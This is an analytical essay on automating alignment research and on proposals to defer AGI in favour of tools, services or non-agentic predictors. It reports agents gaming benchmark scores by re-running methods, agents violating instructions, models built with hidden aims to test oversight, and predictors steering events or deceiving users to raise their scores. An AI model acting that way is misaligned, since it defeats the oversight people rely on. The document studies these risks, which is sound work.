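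Leike also described a way to measure whether a model reports the problems it can detect. Researchers take good answers and plant a subtle flaw in some of them. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed answers from the sound ones, and ask another copy to write critiques. If the first copy recognises 90% of the flaws but the critiques mention only 60%, the "discriminator-critique gap" is 30 percentage points. A large gap means the oversight method misses problems the model could have pointed out.

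Filan pointed out that if people reward critiques that sound right, they may train a critic that is good at sounding right, then use it to train the next one. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and wanted to measure it by deliberately building deceptive models. He would give each model a harmless secret aim, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, and see whether the tests detected it.

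Good methods for validating alignment would be useful even if nobody ever built the automated researcher. Leike's greatest fear was that a company would have a capable system that was probably aligned, while some experts were still worried and each week of delay cost the company a billion dollars. Developers in that position would need evidence, as would any developer that had promised to wait until a system was demonstrably under control.

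### How the goal becomes a reason to build

The plan needs a model intelligent enough to do research, and a way to align it. Leike told Filan that he personally was not working on making models smart enough. He said "I think that will definitely happen", and that many people were working hard on it. His team had tried to get alignment research out of GPT-4, but the model wasn't good enough.

This argument gives no reason to speed up progress in capability. Leike said that if progress slowed, his project would take longer "for the best reasons", because the problem would also be less urgent. Someone who holds his view could welcome a ten-year pause and use the time to improve validation methods on existing models.

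His certainty that somebody would build the model is harder to accept as a neutral forecast because his own employer was one of the companies most likely to build it. An independent academic can treat the progress of frontier laboratories as outside her control, but when a laboratory does the same, its forecast leaves out its own decisions.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) goes further and argues that a safety-minded organisation needs its own frontier models. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on them can produce convincing evidence.

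This goal can easily become a reason to build more capable models, because an organisation that must study frontier models has to keep improving its own as the frontier moves. Anthropic lists capabilities research as one of its three kinds of work because it produces the models that its alignment researchers use. *The Checklist*, an account by Anthropic's Sam Bowman of what success at AI safety would involve, includes "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities" among the preparations. A laboratory that wants only alignment methods can therefore end up training similar models to one that wants AGI, at a similar speed.

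Anthropic acknowledges that safety research could speed up the deployment of harmful technology. It says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it to the public until the gap to other companies' products had narrowed. This is evidence of restraint, though from a time when the company had few customers to lose. Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the document, objects that it never discusses incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

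Anthropic's four reasons show that somebody needs access to frontier models, but people can have access without building them. METR, for example, examined Anthropic's research, although the company kept control of the evidence. A law that gave outside researchers better access would meet most of the need Anthropic describes without adding a competitor to the race.

*Core views* also allows for deferral. If alignment is essentially unsolvable, it says, people "must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". If the problem is nearly that hard, Anthropic suggests halting AI progress while safety research continues. The document warns that signs of such difficulty may be sudden and hard to spot, so this commitment depends heavily on the validation methods that Leike wanted.

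### Can an alignment researcher be kept to alignment?

Critics of the Superalignment plan immediately objected that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI, or very nearly one. Filan put a version of this objection to Leike. The system must be creative, plan towards a goal, learn about the world and think well about how AI systems go wrong, and a system with all these abilities sounds dangerous in itself. It could also do capabilities research, since alignment and capabilities research both consist largely of training models and studying the results.

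Leike replied that nobody can predict the order in which these abilities will appear. A system might become useful for research before it becomes good at deceiving people or copying itself out of the company's computers, and developers can measure each ability separately. He also pointed out that training a large new model takes months, so even if the system found ways to build a better successor, researchers could use the existing system in the meantime.

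His other answer was about numbers. Far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, so if automation benefits both groups equally, he argued, alignment gains more. Whether it does depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers:

| Effect of automation | Capabilities researchers | Alignment researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
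| None yet | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Everyone becomes ten times as productive | equivalent to 10,000 | equivalent to 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 10,000 automated researchers, half on each | 6,000 | 5,100 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10,000 automated researchers, 20% on alignment | 9,000 | 2,100 | 4.3 to 1 |

If automation multiplies every researcher's output equally, alignment research stays as far behind capabilities research as before. It catches up only if somebody gives it a larger share of the automated researchers than it has of the human ones. That is a budget decision, and nothing about the technology guarantees it.

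*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a better reason to go ahead. It argues that if AI sped up capabilities research enormously while safety research still depended on people, who are slow and scarce, safety would fall further behind. The essay recognises that automated alignment research could fail in many ways, but still recommends trying extremely hard to make it work.

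The essay's argument is very persuasive if capabilities research will be automated whatever anyone does. But a government or an agreement between companies could also narrow the gap by slowing that automation. The argument is therefore weaker the more feasible deferral is.

### What would be left to solve

Building the automated researcher means aligning a very capable system, so Filan asked Leike what problems it would then solve that people hadn't already solved in order to build it. This question is similar to the previous objection but distinct from it. Leike at first said he didn't understand the question.

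He answered it later in the interview. People can read and argue with a roughly human-level researcher's work, but a superintelligence could do far more kinds of task, in ways they couldn't follow, so they would need much greater confidence before relying on it. He thought the solution might involve formal proofs or learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees, very different from anything in use. The automated researcher would first work out how to align a slightly better version of itself, which would do the same for its successor.

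Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers only have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field. If humans could ever have worked out how to align superintelligence, he adds, a human-level system can too, and much faster.

This answers Filan if there is a range of systems capable enough to help and still simple enough to check. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that summarised Leike's post, calls the plan the best hope but notes how much it assumes. A particular difficulty is that AI abilities are uneven. A model might write more persuasive papers than its supervisors could but have worse judgment, so a model that is "human-level" on average could be both too persuasive to check and too poor in judgment to help.

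A long chain of successors adds the risk that alignment is lost along the way. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing its alignment on intact, the chance of ten successful handovers in a row would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Later generations may improve these odds by repairing earlier mistakes, but only if somebody notices them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even an honest AI could produce convincing alignment research with critical errors that nobody notices, and that people would then build the next system in the false belief that they had aligned it. The paper sets aside cases in which the AI sabotages the research or no solution is found. Errors could go unnoticed because alignment research includes "fuzzy" tasks, where no test or agreed standard shows whether an answer is right. A comment beneath *Alignment is not solved* adds that human science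 corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so using one copy to check another's work would help very little.

Leike expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them catch some of these shared errors. He also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and that they don't really know why.

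### Alignment as a commercial advantage

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) objects to making alignment methods the goal. He argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever has it, including the power to create dangerous technologies cheaply. An AI escaping human control is only one way that power could do harm. He concludes that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

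RLHF, for example, began as safety research, but it is also a large part of what made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT's success, the practical side of his old alignment team's work spread to other teams at OpenAI and grew to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. Anthropic describes RLHF as research that "also generates economic value" and defends it as a foundation for later safety methods. Both descriptions can be true, because an assistant that does what its user wants is safer in one sense and also a much better product, and the revenue helps to pay for the next model.

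A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the defences Nielsen would rather build, with less powerful technology, are imperfect and only delay the danger. An aligned superintelligence, if one is possible, could provide lasting safety, but only if whoever controls it wants to use it that way. Leike told Filan that his team was working only on how to align one system with one set of values, and left the choice of values and the prevention of misuse to others. In 2026 he wrote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as intelligent.

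Nielsen's objection applies more strongly to training methods than to validation methods. Techniques that make models more obedient almost always make them easier to sell, while a test that reveals whether a model is lying may delay a sale and gives regulators evidence to act on. A researcher who accepted Nielsen's argument but still wanted to work on alignment would have good reason to work on such tests.

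### After Superalignment

In May 2024, less than a year into the four-year plan, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI and the company dissolved the Superalignment team. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike* attributes Leike's departure to concerns about the priority OpenAI gave to safety. He is now head of alignment at Anthropic. His plan never had a proper test at OpenAI, so we can't infer much from its end there about whether automated alignment research can work. But it does show that a research goal inside a company depends on the company's continued support, even if the automated researcher doesn't need to attract customers.

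OpenAI still wants an automated researcher, but for AI research in general. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hopes to have one by March 2028 that can set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Some people hope that such systems could find new ways to align AI by designing their own successors, but many safety experts fear this process.

Leike has grown more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* he reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the reading of transcripts of model behaviour. In an informal poll, managers on the alignment side said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. But he warns that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agrees in Transformer's *No,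 alignment isn't solved* that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will perform on it.

Leike thinks alignment research could do without automated "research taste", the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, because his team spends very little of its time on such decisions. If it spends 5%, automating everything else would make research up to 20 times faster. But 20 times as many experiments would also produce 20 times as many results for someone to judge, so the time spent on these decisions would probably not stay small.

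### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The most detailed test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of the user, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

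Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again. Each attempt began in a fresh session with notes from the earlier ones, which is close to the small, separate tasks Leike had in mind.

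A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If a model behaves well on 60% of test cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that significantly reduced general capability.

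The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

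The contest favoured the agents. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The fairest reading is that rapid, easily repeated trial and error beats a good idea without any feedback, which would probably be true of human researchers too.

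All ten winning methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check for lost capability because it had too few test questions to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Worse instruction-following would be a serious flaw in a commercial chatbot, though perhaps a tolerable one in a system that only does research.

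A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly re-running the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that was might have been flagged less often.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the finished model. This is close to the Superalignment plan of having a weaker model help align a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that supplied the final score. By Leike's standard this is training without separate validation, so it is weaker evidence than the main study, where the hidden benchmark and the conversations kept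 validation separate from training.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no benchmark to optimise. They took the questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so that the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote those submissions knew the subject thoroughly, and they reviewed the agents' papers.

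Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents had sometimes violated their instructions.

Two papers are a small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions from human researchers. Reviewers who have answered a question themselves may also judge a different approach harshly. Still, the same model that beat 28 researchers on measurable problems could not satisfy the experts on open ones. It could evidently do the engineering in both studies, so the difference probably lies in judgment, which Leike's team has found the hardest part of research to improve.

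The two studies suggest that AI can automate a good deal of alignment research before it can do everything a human researcher can, provided that people have first defined a numerical score for the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept roughly this limit, and another version of their paper has the more careful title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. People chose the ten failures and inspected the benchmarks by hand. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. In one trial, removing the survey of existing research cut their score from 29% to 21%, and on flattery 98% of their methods followed a single published approach.

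None of this shows that a narrow system could do the work. Both studies used general frontier models, which had to read papers, write code, plan experiments and explain their results. The same procedure would work equally well with a mathematics benchmark instead of a deception benchmark, and would then be capabilities research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get and the most serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Leike's critics were right that nobody can build an automated alignment researcher that is useful only for alignment.

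The more useful finding for deferral, though, is that a model that already existed in mid-2026 was enough for the measurable part of the work. Developers could apply it to hundreds of known failures without training anything more capable. The case for building a more general system to solve alignment now depends on the part that is hard to measure, where people would also find it hardest to check the system's answers.

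## The view that general intelligence should wait while narrower systems are built

Some people think AGI is possible but too dangerous to build yet. Most of them want AI research to continue, but they want developers to leave out whatever makes AGI dangerous and build everything else, so that people still get most of the benefits.

Proponents of narrower systems disagree about what to leave out. Holden Karnofsky would leave out the ability to act, and Yoshua Bengio would leave out goals. Eric Drexler expects a large collection of separate services to make an all-purpose agent unnecessary. Anthony Aguirre would let developers combine any two of autonomy, generality and high intelligence, but not all three. Some of these systems would know as much as an AGI, so they would not be narrow in the way AlphaFold is. Their breadth would make them more useful than AlphaFold but harder to keep within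 limits.

### Google Maps for every question

Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, when he assessed the Singularity Institute, a small charity that hoped to make a future superintelligence "friendly". In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he complained that the charity had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives, as Google Maps displays a route. Programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so Karnofsky expected that they could build even an AGI as a tool.

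He would therefore allow the system to be broad and intelligent, but not to carry out actions itself. The benefits would come from people acting on its answers. He thought such a tool might even work out how to make agents safe, which is close to the later idea of an automated alignment researcher. If the tool needed more data, it would recommend collecting some. If it could improve its own program, it would do so for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool.

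Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that the word "display" hides most of the difficulty. A driver can check a route by looking at the map, but if a very capable system recommended a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cancer-curing protein, no biologist could confirm that by reading the sequence. Developers would then want the system to give answers people understand, and would need a way to score its explanations.

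Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how scoring an AI system's answers could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, he kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. This answer does well if developers score the system on whether the user's beliefs prove accurate. If they instead score it on how good the outcome is, the system may do better by telling the user something false that leads him to act in a way that raises its score.

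He also doubted that a powerful planner would work like Google Maps internally. Computer scientists needed about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube. A system that did better than people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs.

Yudkowsky argued that building a safe tool takes much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He did not claim that tools are as dangerous as agents, and he allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best choice. I think he was right about the expertise, but Karnofsky's proposal keeps an advantage, because somebody has a chance to refuse a bad plan when it appears on a screen.

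### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone would need a general-purpose agent. He started from the premise that advances in AI would let people automate human tasks bit by bit. AI research consists of such tasks, so he expected people to automate it the same way, which would speed up progress without requiring a system that rewrites itself.

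He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job. One of those jobs is developing new services. A customer describes what she wants, development systems design and test it with human guidance, and the finished product does only that job.

Translation is his main example, and it shows that a system with broad knowledge can have a very limited job. A translator might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is over when it has translated the text. Training it to be better and faster would concentrate its computation on translating, not on acquiring power or making plans for next year.

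Drexler's model has no single agent that modifies itself and pursues long-term goals. Developers can also control each component from outside by limiting its size, the information it receives and what it remembers between jobs, and by having independent systems criticise its work. The model is meant to provide all the benefits of general AI, because Drexler says the "comprehensive" in its name means in effect the same as the "general" in AGI.

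This makes him an unusual advocate of waiting. He argues that AGI agents have little practical value once the services exist, so companies and armies would have little reason to hurry. But he thinks many people want to build AGI for its own sake and probably will "unless actively prevented". He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects advanced services to make such agents easier to build. He hopes the services come first and help people manage the agents.

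Drexler argued that combining every ability in one agent would be harder than building separate components, but a single language model can now translate, write software and give advice. He later accepted that this weakens his argument considerably, though he did not consider it decisive, since developers can still adapt a general model to a limited job. The products largely look as he predicted, but many of them run on the same general model, so the separation he proposed now depends on how companies use the model rather than on what they build.

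### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would change the model itself. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to general agents. They want an AI that, like a scientific theory, describes the world without preferring one outcome over another. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build it, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ways a system can affect the world. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

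*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarises the original design. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, weighting each plausible theory by its probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that bacteria caused a patient's fever and a 30% chance that a virus did. On a certain drug, 90% of patients with the bacterial infection recover, as do 20% of those with the virus. The system should then estimate the patient's chance of recovery on the drug at 69% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), not the 90% it would give if it assumed the more likely cause.

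Scientists could use the system to explain data and judge hypotheses, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including their biases and self-interest. Bengio proposes labelling the training data to separate claims from facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The training data records that the company made the statement and treats whether the product is safe as a separate question. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that users can then ask what the system believes rather than what a person would say. He expects that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

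Even an honest predictor might learn to influence events. If it forecasts a run on a bank and customers believe the forecast, they may withdraw their money and cause the run. If developers reward the system for such successes, it could learn to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio's team therefore wants "consequence-invariant" training, in which the later effects of a prediction never improve the system's score.

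*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) works out this condition mathematically. In one simple case, the state of the world is a point on a line, and the predictor must be symmetric about zero, so if it pushes the world to the right at one point, it must push equally to the left at the mirror-image point. A predictor steering towards 3 would push right from both 1 and −1, so the symmetry rules out that goal. It does not rule out steering towards zero, which would mean pushing left from 1 and right from −1. The protection in this example therefore covers only the goals that the symmetry excludes.

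Bengio's team requires the training process to be symmetric, but not the predictor at every moment, because a half-trained predictor makes uneven mistakes. Bengio also argues that predictors with goals are an exponentially small share of possible predictors, so one is unlikely to appear by accident. This doesn't prove much by itself, because accurate predictors are also a tiny share, and training still produces them by rewarding accuracy. The argument works only if training doesn't reward having goals, which is why consequence-invariance is so important to the plan.

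LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents this work as a new mathematical framework for safe AI. The result is serious, but it doesn't settle whether a system trained this way can match a frontier model. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. In an interview with Bengio, Wiblin (2026) raised the objections of critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and who think it may arrive too late because frontier models advance so fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio replied that it's absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. That is a good reason to want his system first, but it doesn't show that the system can be built in time.

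### Three properties and two caps

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. He proposes laws that would require developers to choose a safer design, rather than relying on them to do so voluntarily.

He defines full AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and thinks the combination is far more dangerous than any of the three alone. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A general system that only answers questions is passive. His rules become stricter as the properties accumulate:

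| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold (intelligence) | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, plus a permanent off-switch and other controls |
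| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy. But GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer and do professional work, so it would probably fall into tier 3. If so, his rules would already apply to products on sale, and a government that adopted the rules would have to decide whether to withdraw some of those products.

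Tier 4 would cap training at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) and running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster running at the speed cap would reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. According to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, 10¹⁸ FLOP per second corresponds very roughly to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

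The caps are mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre calls them a blunt tool and says they probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless they were quite low. For AGI, he relies more on regulation and legal liability.

He also expects the caps to become less effective over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same happened with frontier models, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 6.4 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 10²⁵ in five, or 1% of the cap. An international agency could lower the limit to compensate, or raise it if developers could prove that more powerful systems were safe.

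Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that the benefits would come from giving biologists, chemists and doctors powerful tools and leaving them to do the research. Engineers could also combine several limited systems into a highly capable one, provided people can monitor how the parts work together. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He answers "a clear...maybe" to whether people could manage even the tools, since criminals could misuse them and companies could use them to manipulate customers.

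### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition should not be lifted until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The preamble also says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, so the signatories expect the benefits to come from building those tools instead of superintelligence.

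Bengio signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Mike Mullen, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign at launch. More than 100,000 people have added their names since.

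The list is good evidence that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, at least in the United States, but it provides much less evidence about whether a ban would work. The Statement has no legal force, and its two conditions are vague. Scientists disagree about how to measure AI capabilities, so they could easily disagree about whether a consensus existed. Nobody has said whether "buy-in" means an opinion poll, a vote in a legislature or a treaty, or which countries' publics would count.

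The conditions reverse the usual burden of proof. People who want to stop a system generally have to show that it is dangerous, but under the Statement, those who want to build superintelligence would first have to persuade everyone else.

The Statement doesn't cover AGI that only matches people, so someone could sign it and still want human-level systems as soon as possible, perhaps to do alignment research. Aguirre's essay is stricter, because it would also bar autonomous AGI until developers can show that they control it.

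### A drug programme in three versions

A search for a new drug shows what each kind of system would do. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the most automated approach, in which an AI connected to a robotic laboratory generates hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, processes the results and starts again. ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and it says that only the early shoots of this are visible. Suppose a company has such a laboratory and could use any of three systems:

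| Step | Narrow systems | General non-agentic system | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to target | Rank proteins using one type of data | Weighs all the published evidence and gives each protein a probability | Chooses one and starts work |
| Find the protein's shape | Predict it | Explains which parts of the prediction to trust | Runs the prediction program itself |
| Design molecules | Generate thousands and score them | Compares the best and estimates the chance that each will work | Generates, compares and selects them |
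| Make and test them | Control individual machines | Predicts the results but orders nothing | Orders materials and runs the laboratory |
| Plan the next round | Update the scores | Recommends an experiment for a person to approve | Begins the next experiment |
| Test the drug on people | Spot side effects in scans | Drafts a plan and estimates the risks | Could run much of the trial if the law allowed it |

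With narrow systems, scientists connect the steps themselves. They decide whether a promising protein is worth a year's work and notice when two programs give conflicting results. This is closest to Aguirre's picture of medical research. It also fits Drexler's, although the AI services he describes would eventually connect many of the steps.

A general non-agentic system, such as Karnofsky's tool AI or Bengio's Scientist AI, could help with every step, but a person would have to approve each experiment. A general agent would need approval only where the company or the law required it.

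By Amdahl's law, the proportion of time saved by an agent that works without human review depends on how fast the laboratory is. Suppose each round takes 19 days of laboratory work and two days of review. Twenty rounds take 420 days with the reviewer and 380 without, so the agent saves less than 10%. If robots cut the laboratory work to one day per round, the totals fall to 60 and 20 days, and the agent is three times as fast. The agent saves 40 days in both cases, but trials on people still take years, so a patient waiting for the drug would hardly notice the difference. It might matter a good deal to a company racing a rival to a patent.

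### Putting the answers in a loop

An engineer could turn the general non-agentic system in this example into the agent by writing a short program, without retraining the model. The program would query the system for the next experiment, send the answer to the laboratory, add the results to the data and repeat. Karnofsky's proposal relies on the separation between calculating and acting, but that separation also lets anyone with access to the calculations add software that acts on them.

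Gwern, who argues that tools tend to become agents anyway, also points out that a question-answering system might influence people even without a loop. It could encourage them to ask easy questions, or steer events to make its predictions easier to get right. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this, but it can't stop an engineer from writing the loop.

Karnofsky answered a related objection that people racing for power would choose agents over tools. He argued that anyone who did this would be ignoring ordinary caution and probably wouldn't bother with a careful theory of friendly AI either. Society would therefore need security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it means that keeping AI systems as tools depends on maintaining that security.

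Aguirre deals with the loop in his legal definitions. A system counts as "passive" only if its ability to act would remain very limited "even under modest modification". A general model that anyone could turn into an agent in an afternoon would fail this test, even if its developer sold it only for answering questions. The rule closes a loophole, but it would also exclude many of the general tools that were supposed to deliver the benefits. For its model to qualify, a company might have to keep it on its own computers and control how customers connected it to other software.

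Bengio now accepts the loop and wants to make it safe. He told Wiblin that new research could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent while keeping its safety guarantees. *AI Safety* describes a setup in which an agent proposes installing a software update and the predictor forecasts the consequences, with independent checks and operational controls around both.

This kind of guardrail needs very strict limits because agents act so often. If it allows any action with an estimated risk of serious harm up to 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day at that limit would cause serious harm about every ten days. At a limit of 1 in 10 million, it would do so about every 27 years. The predictor's estimates would have to be reliable for risks that small, and testers would need tens of millions of trials to check them directly. Some harmful plans consist of steps that each look harmless,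 so the predictor would also have to judge the whole plan.

If Bengio's programme succeeds, developers would wait for a trustworthy predictor and then build agents around it, so the programme is less of an alternative to agents than it first appears.

### When the services add up

Drexler's proposal has a similar problem. If thousands of services can together do everything an AGI could, and one of them coordinates the rest, a customer may see no difference between the collection and a single general agent.

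He replies that a collection of services differs in structure from a single agent, even if the two look alike from outside. A customer can consult one service and then ask its competitor to criticise the answer, which she can't do with a single agent. Two services may also have opposing jobs, such as proposing a design and finding its flaws, so the collection need not have any overall goal. A component that only turns inputs into outputs and keeps no memory between jobs cannot conspire with the others.

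This is a good answer to the claim that a group of intelligent systems must behave like one agent. It doesn't show that such a group never will, and Drexler calls unintended agent-like behaviour "a real concern" that needs more study. His safeguards also depend on services differing from one another, but copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes.

Services could also change society as much as an AGI would. A company that replaces its whole staff with 500 specialised systems cuts as many jobs as one that replaces them with a single general agent. Drexler's model mainly addresses the fear of losing control of the AI itself, and does little about mass unemployment or the power of whoever owns the machines.

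Aguirre's caps would limit such collections as well, because he counts all the computation that contributes to an output, including the training of every model involved. If a company trained 20 models with 10²⁶ FLOP each and combined them to produce one answer, the total would be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the cap. Developers therefore couldn't escape the limit by dividing a large system into small ones. But the rule would also restrict some of the composite tools that Aguirre recommends, unless their parts were fairly small.

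### Making autonomy expensive

Perhaps users won't accept tools that only give advice. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and factory robots move parts instead of suggesting that a worker move them. Gwern argued that customers mostly want the job done, not advice on how to do it.

Drexler would reply that these customers want autonomous services, not an AGI. That is true of most purchases, but not when someone wants an AI to make money by any legal means without supervision. Such an open-ended task calls for an agent with few limits, and plenty of people would pay for one.

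Aguirre replies that the law can change what is profitable. Under ordinary negligence law, victims generally have to prove that a company was at fault. He would impose strict liability on systems in the triple overlap, so companies would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could be crimes. Developers of systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe could apply for a "safe harbour" and stay under the ordinary rules. He compares this with the law on transporting explosives and other hazardous materials.

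Suppose letting an AI act without human approval would earn a company an extra $200 million a year, but with a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If victims can prove fault in one case out of ten, the company expects to pay $50 million a year, so removing the human is profitable. Under strict liability it expects to pay the full $500 million, so removing the human loses $300 million a year, and the company no longer wants to sell autonomy even though customers want it as much as before.

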